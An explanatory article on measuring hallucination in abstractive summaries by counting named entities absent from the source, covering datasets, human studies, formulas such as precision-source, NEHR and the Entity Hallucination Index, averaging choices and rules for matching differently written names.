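# Novel-entity rates as a measure of hallucination in abstractive summarisation

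## Why count entities that are missing from the source

A novel-entity rate is the share of names, dates, numbers and technical terms in a machine-written text (the *output*) that have no counterpart in the text the system was given (the *source*). Researchers apply it mostly to summaries. If a summary of a news article mentions the UK and the article never does, the summariser has added it, and a short program can detect this by searching the article. The rate is therefore an easily computed sign of hallucination, which is generated content that the source does not support. A *reference summary* is a human-written summary that a dataset pairs with the source.

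### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summariser copies sentences or phrases from the source, so it has almost no way to introduce invented content. An abstractive one writes new sentences, which may paraphrase one passage or merge several. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes a question-answering test for summaries, describes extractive systems as largely faithful because they copy, and reports more factual errors as the output shares less wording with its source. Hallucination is therefore mainly a problem for abstractive systems, and today's language models normally summarise abstractively.

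The field's standard score, ROUGE, does not detect hallucination because its calculation ignores the source. *ROUGE* (2004) describes a software package that counts the units an output shares with human-written summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts adjacent pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. An invented surname counts as one unmatched word, the same as a harmless synonym, and if the reference summary contains the same unsupported detail, the invention raises the score.

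Counting shared words also barely penalises small changes that greatly alter meaning. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, compare "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver". If the first is the reference, the second contains all seven of its words and adds one, so recall is 7/7, precision is 7/8, and ROUGE-1 (the harmonic mean of the two) is about 0.93, even though the sentences have opposite meanings.

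Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE scores and people's judgements of whether a summary kept to its source, where 1 would mean identical orderings. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) describes a manual check of 200 article-summary pairs from abstractive systems, which found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them. Researchers at the time usually evaluated summaries with ROUGE and occasionally with human ratings of relevance and fluency, none of which tested for these inconsistencies.

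### Faithfulness, factuality and kinds of hallucination

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. If an article misprints a vote count and the summary repeats the misprint, the summary is faithful but not factual. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes consistency checking, which uses only the source, from fact checking, which uses all available knowledge.

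Maynez and colleagues illustrate two kinds of hallucination with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London. One system generated a faithful statement that Goldsmith would contest the mayoral election. Another generated the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the mayoralty, but it does not say that Khan had ever held the office. This is an intrinsic hallucination, because the output misrepresents material in the source. A different system generated the name "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic hallucination because the source neither states nor implies that anyone is called Nigel.

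The year 2016, which one output gave as the date of the election, is a more awkward case. The article never mentions the year, so the addition is extrinsic, but it is also correct, so it counts as a factual hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether to treat such additions as faults, and Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary.

### From named entities to a count

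Named-entity recognition (NER) software finds names and similar expressions in text, marks where each one starts and ends, and gives each a type. The usual types are people, organisations, locations, countries and other political units, dates, times, amounts of money, percentages and other quantities. Specialised systems add genes, chemicals or medical codes. The definition of a named entity is not strict. NER systems commonly mark both "2001", which is one particular year, and "June", which could be any June. Pronouns and ordinary nouns such as "the bank" are not named entities. Much of the research on summaries uses the NER component of spaCy, an open-source language-processing library.

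Entities are sensible to count because they carry so much of what a reader could check. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) focus on people, places, dates and numbers, reasoning that a summary needs them to express its most important information. Kryściński and colleagues also found that summarisers' errors most often involved wrong entity names, numbers or pronouns, while negation errors were less common.

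Paraphrase is another reason to count new entities rather than all new words. A good abstractive summary uses many words that the source lacks, so counting every new word would mostly flag good writing. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, found that 36% of the single words in one dataset's reference summaries, and 83% of the word pairs, did not occur in the articles. Names leave much less room for rewording. Someone paraphrasing an article about Italy can change every verb in it but will probably still write "Italy", and has no reason to bring in another country.

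Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. The source article was about a coffee study involving people in Italy and the Netherlands. In the system's summary, people there were likely to drink fewer cups than "those in the UK", but the UK does not appear in the article. NER finds three places in the summary, and only two of them are in the source. The novel-entity rate, which is the number of novel entities divided by the number of all entities in the output, is therefore one third.

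An entity missing from the source can still be correct, and many errors involve no missing entities. The output that correctly supplied the year 2016 also described a Conservative MP named "Zac Goldwin" who wanted to become Labour's candidate. A search for full names would flag "2016", which is true, and "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. It would miss the error of a Conservative standing for Labour, because the article mentions both parties. Nan and colleagues treat such errors, where the entities are all in the source but the relation between them is wrong, as a separate and much harder problem.

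### Three news datasets

Much of the evidence on novel entities comes from news articles, and in particular from three datasets whose reference summaries have quite different origins.

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) introduced CNN/DailyMail as a reading test, pairing stories from the two news websites with queries. Each query was a bullet point from the story's summary with one entity blanked out for the machine to fill in. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) put the bullets back in their original order and treated them as a multi-sentence summary. That paper's experiments on the dataset used a version with numbered placeholders instead of names, so they are of little use for studying invented names.

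Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) built the Newsroom dataset from the descriptions that publishers embed in their web pages for search engines and social media. They collected these from archived pages of 38 publishers, dated 1998 to 2017, and removed summaries that looked like automatic copies of the article's text. The remaining summaries range from nearly verbatim extracts to complete rewrites.

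Narayan and colleagues built the XSum dataset, short for extreme summarisation, using BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. They used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source.

| Dataset | Article-summary pairs | Average article | Average summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 311,672 | 766 words | 53 words |
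| Newsroom | 1,321,995 | 659 words | 27 words |
| XSum | 226,711 | 431 words | 23 words |

XSum removes the opening sentence of a news story and uses it as the reference summary. That sentence is where a journalist tends to give a person's full name and office, or name the country the story is about. Later paragraphs may refer only to "Mr Juncker", so the remaining text may never include his first name. Wang and colleagues found this so often that they added the summary back to the article before asking people to judge outputs against it. Nan and colleagues found that about a fifth of the names in XSum's reference summaries have no match in the source, compared with 3 to 4% in CNN/DailyMail. They suspect that hallucinations come largely from this mismatch, which is plausible because a system that learns to imitate such references learns to supply details that are missing from the source.

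### The human study of 2020

Maynez and colleagues used XSum for the most cited measurement of hallucination in summaries. They drew 500 articles at random from its test set and, for each one, took the reference summary and the outputs of four systems trained on XSum. PtGen was a recurrent network that could copy words from the source, and TConvS2S was a convolutional network. TranS2S and BertS2S were both Transformers, but TranS2S started from random weights while BertS2S started from the weights of the pretrained model BERT.

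Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked every span the article did not support, and classified each span as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one word that all three marked. Their word-by-word agreement was substantial, with Fleiss's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.67 and 0.73.

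| Summaries | With intrinsic hallucination | With extrinsic hallucination | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Human references | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The hallucination rate for the systems is therefore 73.1% to 79.3%. In a later paper, Cao and colleagues write that 64.1% of the BERT-based system's summaries contained hallucinations, but that figure counts only extrinsic ones; the total is 73.1%. The "about 30%" that Nan and colleagues quote for fabricated facts comes from a 2018 paper by Ziqiang Cao and others, not from this study.

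These percentages count summaries with any unsupported content, even a single word, so they are not novel-entity rates. The spans that annotators marked averaged six to eight words, much longer than most names. The percentages are also hard to apply to other datasets. By the same standard, 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists contained hallucinations, which reflects the missing opening sentence more than carelessness. Maynez and colleagues reasoned that a problem in such short summaries must also exist in datasets with longer ones. That may well be true, but the XSum rate is a poor guide to how common the problem is in those datasets.

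The intrinsic rates are clearer evidence against the systems, since all four had more than twice the references' rate. PtGen, the system with the copying mechanism, had the lowest extrinsic rate but the highest intrinsic rate, so its summaries misused source material more often than the other systems' did, even though their vocabulary looked faithful to the source.

Most of the additions were not harmless background knowledge either. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated system summaries were true. Even for BertS2S, which did best, only 7.8% of all summaries were unfaithful but judged true by all three annotators.

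### What has changed with current models

Those four systems are long obsolete. Current language models can write summaries on instruction without having trained on XSum's references, and the better ones hallucinate much less. Model size makes a large difference. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports unfaithful summaries for 25% of XSum articles with Llama 3.1 8B (eight billion parameters) and for 70% with Llama 3.2 1B (one billion). On CNN/DailyMail the figures were 17% and 64%. The smaller model did nearly as badly on CNN/DailyMail, which doesn't have XSum's defect, so missing opening sentences cannot be the main cause of its errors. The 2025 labels do not come from the 2020 annotation procedure, so the drop from 73% to 25% is only a rough indication of progress.

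Larger models do better still. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, as judged by another language model across summarisation and other tasks. Newer models have since overtaken these. The company Vectara, which has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023, has moved to a harder benchmark meant to challenge models such as GPT-5.

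Widely used products still produce unsupported content. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the pages they cited. This rate is per claim, so it cannot be compared with the per-summary rates above, and it does not separate invented names from other unsupported statements.

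Better detectors now exist, including language models that check the output against the source. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), both these models and purpose-built detection models still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. A novel-entity count is far cruder, but anyone can check a flagged name by searching for it in the source.

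## Computing the rate step by step

Papers that report a novel-entity rate mostly build on a formula of Nan and colleagues, who count the matched entities instead and call their share precision-source:

precision-source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

Here h is the output (the "hypothesis") and s is the source. N(h) is the number of entities in the output, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that have a match in the source. The novel-entity rate is the remainder:

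novel-entity rate = 1 − N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

The coffee summary, with one novel place out of three, has a precision-source of 2/3.

The two counts in the formula depend on several decisions: which types of entity to include, whether to count repeats, and how closely an entity has to resemble something in the source. Researchers who use the same formula make different choices, which can change the rate severalfold.

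### Extracting entities and choosing types

NER software lists the entities, so its mistakes affect the rate. If it misses an invented name in the output, the name is left out of both counts and the rate falls. If it mistakes an ordinary phrase for a name and the source expresses the same idea in other words, the rate rises. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, use a strong NER system called FLERT. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 90.9% on OntoNotes, a large annotated dataset, so it still makes a fair number of errors. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), which calls the same ratio NEPrec and applies it to summaries of Indian court judgments, warns that the measure is only as accurate as the NER model used.

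The next decision is which types to keep. Nan and colleagues keep seven, all of them names:

- people
- organisations
- countries, cities and states
- other locations
- buildings and other facilities
- nationalities and religious or political groups
- events

They leave out dates, times and numbers, because the same value can be written in many ways and a search for one form often misses another. Akani and colleagues include quantities, and Cao and colleagues include dates and plain numbers. A names-only rate can give a perfect score to a summary that gets the death toll wrong. A rate that includes numbers counts harmless rounding as novel unless the matching rule allows for it.

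### Repeated entities

Suppose a summary names the right hospital once and an invented doctor four times. Counting every mention gives a novel-entity rate of 4/5, while counting distinct entities gives 1/2. The first rate better reflects how much of the text is affected, and the second better reflects how many names a reader would need to check.

Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) define the ratio over sets in *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, so each entity counts once. *GUMsley* (2024), which tests whether summaries include a document's most important entities, also scores unique entities rather than mentions. Removing duplicates requires its own matching rule to decide whether "Dr Osei" and "Osei" are one entity or two. The choice between counting unique entities and counting mentions should rarely matter for one-sentence summaries with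 about two entities each, like those in XSum. It matters more for long outputs that mention the same people repeatedly.

### Matching against the source

A program can search for an output entity in the source text or in the list of entities that NER extracted from it. Nan and colleagues search the text, while Zhang and colleagues compare the sets of entities extracted from the source and the output. Comparing sets is more fragile, because NER has to find the entity in both texts and mark the same start and end each time. If it extracts "Dr Amara Osei" from the source and "Osei" from the output, an exact comparison finds no match, even though the surname appears in the source.

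Searching the text avoids that problem but can produce accidental matches. Nan and colleagues ignore capitalisation and accept a match on any part of a name, apart from stop words such as "the", so "Harvard" can match "Harvard University". Under this rule, the town of Reading matches a word in any article that contains the verb "reading".

A much stricter rule makes sense where the task is to copy, because any other wording is a failure. *SEER* (2025) asks language models to pick out the passages in a text that express emotion, and defines its hallucination rate as the share of returned spans that do not appear in the original. Spans must match the original exactly, apart from punctuation and capitals. In one basic retrieval task the rate was 16.3% for Phi4-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters. Ignoring punctuation would be risky for financial summaries, because "£2.4m" and "£24m"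 become identical without the decimal point.

Nan and colleagues checked their procedure by hand on ten XSum reference summaries and found that it had identified and matched every entity correctly. At about two entities per summary, the sample contained roughly 20 entities. Finding no errors among 20 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level, so the check rules out gross failure but little else.

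### A worked example

Suppose an article from 2026 reports on a trial at a Leeds hospital. Dr Amara Osei started the trial on 3 March with 1,240 patients and a budget of £2.4m. A system summarises the article: "Osei's £2.4m NHS trial at Leeds General Infirmary has enrolled 1,200 people since March 2026." The summary contains six entities, and the table shows how three sets of rules classify them.

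| Output entity | Exact search, all types | Partial matching, names only | All types, with partial names, rounding and dates resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds General Infirmary | novel | matched | matched |
| Osei | matched | matched | matched |
| March 2026 | novel | not counted | matched |
| 1,200 | novel | not counted | matched |
| £2.4m | matched | not counted | matched |
| NHS | novel | novel | novel |
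| **Novel-entity rate** | **4/6 (67%)** | **1/3 (33%)** | **1/6 (17%)** |

The exact search looks for each string in the article's text. It finds "£2.4m", and "Osei" inside "Dr Amara Osei". If the program instead compares the output's entities with a list of the source's entities, "Osei" also has no match and the rate rises to 5/6.

The names-only rule drops the date and both numbers, leaving three entities. "Leeds" is enough to match the hospital, and only "NHS" has no match. The third rule restores the date and numbers. It treats 1,200 as a rounded form of 1,240 and uses the article's publication date to place "3 March" in March 2026.

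The same sentence can score anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on the rule. Even the lowest rate may be wrong. "NHS" is novel under every rule, yet a hospital in Leeds is very likely to belong to the NHS. "Leeds General Infirmary" passes both lenient rules, but Leeds has more than one hospital and the article doesn't identify which one.

### One ratio under several names

Akani and colleagues call their version the named entity hallucination risk, or NEHR. For a document d and a summary s it is:

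NEHR(d, s) = (1 − |entities in both d and s| / |entities in s|) × 100

The vertical bars mean "the number of", and s stands for the summary, not for the source as it does in Nan and colleagues' formula. Despite the different notation, NEHR is one minus precision-source, as a percentage, with quantities included. Cao and colleagues report the novel-entity rate as "% ENFS", the percentage of entities in the generated summary that are not found in the source. Zhang and colleagues count matches, as Nan and colleagues do, and call the result entity coverage precision.

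All four papers report a figure for BART, a pretrained Transformer, after fine-tuning on XSum. Converted to novel-entity rates, the figures are far apart.

| Measure | Original form | Entities counted | Novel-entity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-source | share matched | seven types of name | 6.1% |
| NEHR | share novel | names and quantities | 27.7% |
| % ENFS | share novel | names, dates and numbers | 42.0% |
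| Entity coverage precision | share matched | all named entities | 45.9% |

The matching rules and the choice of types explain part of the spread, and the test articles explain another part. Nan and colleagues first removed every article whose reference summary contained a name with no match in the source, which left 7,574 of the 11,299 in Xsum's test set. The remaining articles contain the names a good summary needs, so a system has less need to add others. The papers also differ in how they generated the summaries. None of them varies one setting at a time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributes.

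A novel-entity rate from one paper is a poor benchmark for a rate from another, even if both papers use the same model and dataset. Comparing two systems is reasonable if the same program scores both on the same articles.

### Averaging over many summaries

An evaluation normally covers hundreds or thousands of summaries, and there are two common ways to combine them. Call the number of entities in the first summary m₁ and the number of novel ones n₁, and so on up to the last of K summaries. The pooled rate, or micro-average, adds up the counts before dividing:

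pooled rate = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K)

The per-summary rate, or macro-average, divides first and then takes the mean:

per-summary rate = (n₁/m₁ + n₂/m₂ + … + n_K/m_K) / K

If one summary has a single entity, which is novel, and another has nine entities that all have matches, the pooled rate is 1/10, or 10%. The per-summary rate is the mean of 100% and 0%, or 50%. Pooling gives every entity equal weight, so long summaries dominate. Because the per-summary rate weights summaries equally, one novel entity in a short summary can raise it a lot.

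In practice the two rates are often close. Nan and colleagues report both, and for BART on their filtered XSum test set the novel-entity rates are 6.1% per summary and 6.4% pooled. PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, has a larger but still small gap, 6.1% against 6.9%. XSum's summaries are all about the same length, which limits how much the weighting can change the rate. The difference could be much larger in a collection that mixes headlines with ten-page reports.

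Stating the calculation in words is safer than relying on the terms "micro" and "macro", because their meaning depends on what a paper groups by. *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (2025), a paper on extracting facts from text, pools its micro-average over documents as above, but its macro-average gives equal weight to each relation type rather than each document. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) calculates its micro-average as the plain mean over all query-document pairs, and its macro-average by first averaging within each query. By that usage, a plain mean over summaries would be a micro-average.

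#### The share of summaries with a novel entity

A third figure is the percentage of summaries that contain at least one novel entity, which Akani and colleagues call "%HallSum". It answers a different question: how often would a reader meet an unmatched entity at all? For BART they found:

| Dataset | NEHR | Summaries with at least one novel entity |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.5% | 3.86% |
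| XSum | 27.67% | 52.48% |

If the NEHR figures are means over all summaries, dividing the first column by the second gives the average rate within the affected summaries. This is about 13% on CNN/DailyMail and about 53% on XSum. The XSum figure is consistent with summaries that have around two entities, one of them novel.

The share of summaries with at least one novel entity depends heavily on length. If each entity had an independent 5% chance of being novel, about 10% of summaries with two entities would contain a novel one, compared with 23% of those with five and 64% of those with 20. Real errors are not independent, since a system that confuses two people may get several names wrong together, but the share still rises with length. A system that writes longer summaries will therefore look worse even if it is no more likely to invent any particular name.

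#### Outputs without entities

If the output has no entities, the rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Such outputs are not rare when the average summary has two entities, and counting only names produces more of them because it excludes numbers and dates.

A summary with no entities needs no special treatment in the pooled rate, because it adds nothing to either sum. For the per-summary rate, it can be left out or scored as zero. If 20 of 100 summaries have no entities and the other 80 have an average rate of 10%, leaving out the 20 gives 10%, and scoring them as zero gives 8%. Scoring them as zero also rewards a system for avoiding names. Leaving them out is the better default, as long as the evaluation also reports how many there were, because the averages for two systems may then cover different sets of articles. For the share of summaries with a novel entity, a summary with no entities counts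 as not having one.

### Comparing with the reference summary

A summary can take every entity from the source and still pick the wrong ones. Nan and colleagues therefore add two measures that compare the output with the reference summary, which they call the target and write as t:

precision-target = N(h ∩ t) / N(h)

recall-target = N(h ∩ t) / N(t)

Precision-target is the share of the output's entities that have a match in the reference. Recall-target is the same number of matches divided by the number of entities in the reference, so it falls when the output omits important entities. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

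Suppose the human-written summary of the Leeds trial names Leeds General Infirmary, Amara Osei, NHS England and Yorkshire. With partial matching, all three names in the system's summary have a match, so precision-target is 3/3. Recall-target is 3/4, because Yorkshire is missing, and F1 is about 0.86. Precision-source for the same three names is only 2/3, because "NHS" does not appear in the article. "NHS" still counts as correct against the reference, because the journalist also used information from outside the article. Nan and colleagues filtered their test set to avoid giving credit for such entities.

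Their results for BART show how far the measures can diverge:

| Dataset (filtered) | Precision-source | Precision-target | Recall-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 97.2% | 65.4% | 70.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 99.5% | 66.0% | 74.7% |
| XSum | 93.9% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

Averaged across summaries, about a third of the names in BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries were missing from the reference, but only one in 200 was missing from the source, so nearly all the disagreement was about which of the source's names to mention. Of the three datasets, XSum has the most names missing from the source but also the best agreement with the references. A low precision-target, the share of a summary's names that also appear in the reference, is therefore not evidence of hallucination.

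Some papers nevertheless use agreement with the reference to define hallucination. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, study legal summaries, where experts often cite related laws that the source does not mention. They calculate a "non-factual hallucination rate" as the share of output entities that are absent from the reference, or one minus precision-target.

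This measure differs greatly from a novel-entity rate. For one summariser on EU legal acts, trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues, 34% of the output's entities were in the source, but only 21% were in both the source and the reference. The measure counted the other 13% as non-factual, even though they came from the source, because the experts had not chosen to mention them. Bendahman and colleagues report the source comparison separately. They also calculate recall against the source, which is the share of the source's entities that the output includes, but a summary is supposed to leave most of those out.

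### The Entity Hallucination Index

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, try to combine both comparisons in one number, the Entity Hallucination Index (EHI). Despite the name, a higher score is meant to be better. The index uses three sets of distinct entities: I from the source (the input), R from the reference and G from the generated output. It treats names that differ only in capitals as duplicates, and expands acronyms such as "WHO". The paper then defines five factors:

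- Extractiveness: EF = 3|I ∩ R ∩ G| / (|I| + |R| + |G|)
- Positive hallucination: PH = 2|R ∩ G| / (|R| + |G|)
- Over-focus: OF = 2|I ∩ G| / (|I| + |G|)
- Negative hallucination: NH = (|G| − (|R ∩ G| + |I ∩ G| − |I ∩ R ∩ G|)) / |G|
- Lost focus: LF = (|R| − |I ∩ R| + |I ∩ R ∩ G|) / (|R| + |G|)

The symbol ∩ marks the entities that sets have in common. Negative hallucination is the closest relative of the novel-entity rate, as it is the share of output entities found in neither the source nor the reference. The index raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each factor, and divides the total for the two desirable factors by the total for all five:

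EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

The simplest test is a perfect output, where the source, reference and output all contain the same entities. Then EF, PH and OF are 1, NH is 0 and LF is 0.5. The numerator is 2e, or 5.44, and the denominator is 3e + 1 + e^0.5, or 10.80. The score is 0.503.

If all the entities in a summary are invented and the reference takes all of its entities from the source, NH is 1 and the other four factors are 0, so the score is 2/(4 + e), or 0.298. Katwe and colleagues report exactly 0.298 for a medical summary with fabricated conditions, so at least some of their results follow the printed formula.

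The illustrative case studies report EHI scores that this formula cannot produce. One describes a financial summary with correct entities and an EHI of 0.92. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so even an impossible ideal, with both desirable factors at 1 and all the others at 0, would score only 2e/(2e + 3), or 0.644. Reachable scores are lower, at around 0.51. The opposite extreme, with both desirable factors at 0 and all the others at 1, gives 2/(2 + 3e), or 0.197, which rules out the 0.19 in another case study. The range is narrow because e^0 is 1, so a factor of zero still adds 1 to the total and pulls the score towards the middle. The case-study figures may come from a different version of the index.

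More worrying than the narrow range is the order in which the formula ranks outputs:

| Case | Novel-entity rate | EHI |
|---|---|---|
| Source, reference and output share all entities | 0% | 0.503 |
| Output matches the reference, but the source has none of these entities | 100% | 0.505 |
| Output is wholly invented; reference comes from the source | 100% | 0.298 |
| Output and reference each use a different half of the source's entities | 0% | 0.336 |
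| Source has ten entities; reference and output use the same four | 0% | 0.514 |
| The same output plus a fifth entity from the source | 0% | 0.489 |
| The same output plus an invented fifth entity | 20% | 0.490 |

The second row scores slightly higher than the first, although none of its entities are in the source. The fourth row is entirely faithful at the level of entities, but it scores only 0.04 more than a complete fabrication because it includes source entities that the reference left out.

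The printed formulas for over-focus and lost focus do not match the paper's descriptions of them. Katwe and colleagues describe over-focus as covering source entities that the output includes and the reference does not, but the formula counts every entity that the output shares with the source, including those also in the reference. They describe lost focus as reference content missing from the output, but its numerator adds the number of reference entities absent from the source to the number that all three texts share. In the ten-entity example, dropping one of the four correct entities lowers lost focus from 0.50 to 0.43, when it should rise.

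The last two rows matter most for anyone using EHI to detect hallucination. Adding a genuine entity from the source to the output worsens its EHI slightly more than adding an invented one, because the genuine entity raises over-focus. The plain novel-entity rate separates the two outputs correctly, at 0% with the genuine entity and 20% with the invented one, and doesn't need a reference summary.

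## Matching names that are written differently

A program that looks for a summary's names in an article needs a rule for when two strings count as the same name. A strict rule flags correct names that the summary writes differently, while a loose one accepts names that belong to somebody else.

Exact matching can wrongly count entities as novel. Akani and colleagues took 145 entities from CNN/DailyMail summaries that had no exact match in the article, and three annotators examined each one. The published percentages imply that about 86 of the 145 (59%) were in the article, either misspelt or in another form, such as a date in a different format.

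The table lists seven rules, roughly from strict to loose. Each example gives the source's wording first and the output's second.

| Rule | False alarm it removes | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | "Dr Amara Osei" → "Osei" | "Nigeria" → "Niger" |
| Case-folded string | "NATO" → "Nato" | "us", the pronoun → "US" |
| Any shared word sequence | "Obama" → "Barack Obama" | "Stanford University" → "Harvard University" |
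| Acronym expansion | "WHO" → "World Health Organization" | "ABA", the American Bar Association → "American Bankers Association" |
| Alias list | "New York" → "Big Apple" | "Saints", meaning St Johnstone → "Southampton" |
| Coreference | "Colonel Qaddafi" → "Muammar Gaddafi" | "the club's captain" → the wrong player, described as captain |
| Entity linking | "Burma" → "Myanmar" | "Washington", the state → "Washington DC" |

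### Exact strings and shared words

An exact search for the same characters anywhere in the article finds "Niger" inside "Nigeria" unless it is restricted to whole words. Case folding, which converts both texts to lower case before the comparison, helps because publications capitalise acronyms differently. It causes false matches only with names that are also ordinary words, but one of these, "US", is very common in news and would match the pronoun "us".

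Nan and colleagues use a much looser rule, which counts a name as matched if the article contains any part of it other than a stop word. "Harvard University" matches an article that mentions only Stanford University, because both names contain "University". An invented council, hospital or football club called United also matches if the article mentions another one. Adding generic words like these to the stop list would catch many of these errors with little downside.

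People's names are harder, because the shared word is usually a surname, which is good evidence of a match. Zhang and colleagues describe an article in which the "Saints captain Anderson" accuses a Rangers player, Kiernan, of punching him. BART called the two men Gary Anderson and John Kiernan, but their names were Steven Anderson and Rob Kiernan. Both of BART's names pass the shared-word rule despite the invented first names, because the surnames are in the article. So does "Nigel Goldsmith", the invented candidate from the 2020 human study.

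Yet the rule is right to accept some additions of this form. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary correctly gives his full name, Jean-Claude Juncker. Comparing strings cannot separate the two cases, because in both the surname is in the article and the first name is not.

*Bias in News Summarization* (2023) uses a stricter rule for people. The surname has to match, and any other word in the name has to be a title or that person's first name. This works well there because the researchers assigned the names in the dataset, so every first name is available to the program. Ordinary articles often leave out the first name, and the rule would then have to reject a correct one, such as "Jean-Claude", along with a wrong one, such as "Gary". It would also accept a wrong title, such as "President Anderson" for a footballer.

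### Acronyms and aliases

Expanding acronyms is simple with a list of their full forms. Applying the list to extracted entities, as Katwe and colleagues do, is safer than applying it to the full text. A case-insensitive search of the full text for "WHO" would match the pronoun "who" in almost any news story and count the World Health Organization as mentioned.

Programs can also guess an acronym by taking the first letter of each word in a name. This covers organisations that no list includes, but many organisations share initials, and the initials alone don't show which one is meant.

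Alias lists can match names that look nothing alike. Akani and colleagues treat "New York" and "Big Apple" as the same entity, so a summary may use either. But nicknames are often ambiguous. "Saints" can mean St Johnstone, Southampton or a team in New Orleans, and matching from a list without checking the rest of the article will accept any of them.

### Coreference

Coreference resolution software groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, including pronouns and descriptions. A researcher can append the summary to the article, run the software on the combined text, and check whether each name in the summary is grouped with an expression from the article. The software uses context as well as spelling, so it can connect two transliterations of a Libyan leader's name. But context can also cause errors. If the article mentions an unnamed captain and the summary gives the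 captain a false name, the software may group the two because they share a description.

*GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) measured this trade-off on documents from 12 genres, from news to unscripted conversation. It tested how well several methods could identify which of a document's entities a summary mentioned. Precision is the share of proposed matches that were correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the method found.

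| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| String matching, with some partial matches | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, a 2024 language model | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Stanza, a coreference model | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Classifier combining all three | 0.98 | 0.83 |

A novel-entity count wrongly flags an entity if the method misses its match in the source, and may overlook an invented entity if the method matches it incorrectly. String matching was almost never wrong when it found a match, but it missed 61% of the true matches. Stanza missed 18%, but more than a quarter of the matches it found were wrong.

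String matching would probably do better on names alone than it does in these figures. Lin and Zeldes include unnamed entities, such as "the prevalence of racial discrimination in the United States", which writers reword far more freely than a surname. However, the summary writers had instructions to stay close to the document's wording, which made matching easier. Current language models would probably do better than GPT-4o.

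The combined classifier's good result would not carry over fully to detecting hallucinations. Besides the three methods' decisions, the classifier uses the entity's type, the genre and how early the entity appears in the document. Position helps to predict whether a summary mentions an entity, because early entities are more likely to be included, but it provides no evidence that a particular name in the summary refers to that entity.

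### Entity linking

An entity linker assigns each name to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata. It finds the names, collects possible entries for each, then uses the context to pick one. If "Burma" in the article and "Myanmar" in the summary are assigned to the same entry, they match.

Linking can also be stricter than comparing strings, because it can separate Georgia the country from Georgia the US state, which every string rule treats as identical. Its errors come mostly from the last step, choosing an entry for each name. A linker that favours famous entries may link "Washington" to the US capital in an article about Washington state, and then "Washington DC" in the summary would not be counted as novel.

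Many people in local news have no entry. A linker can report that it found none, but two names without entries may refer to different people, so the program still needs one of the string rules to compare them.

These rules don't cover names that the source implies but never uses in any form. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, discuss an article about a statue in Portsmouth, for which a system's summary placed the statue in Hampshire. Portsmouth is in Hampshire, but they count the county as an inconsistency because the article never mentions it. Akani and colleagues would accept a similar step from New York to the USA because a reader can infer it. They disagree about what a summary may add, so a better list of aliases would not settle the question.

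### When the software misreads the names

Even a perfect matching rule depends on NER finding the names. Suppose NER misses one name in ten, each name occurs once in the article, and the misses are independent. If the program compares the entities extracted from the summary with those extracted from the article, a summary that copies every name correctly would have a novel-entity rate of 10%, because a tenth of its names would be missing from the article's list. The rate would be zero if the program searched the article's text instead.

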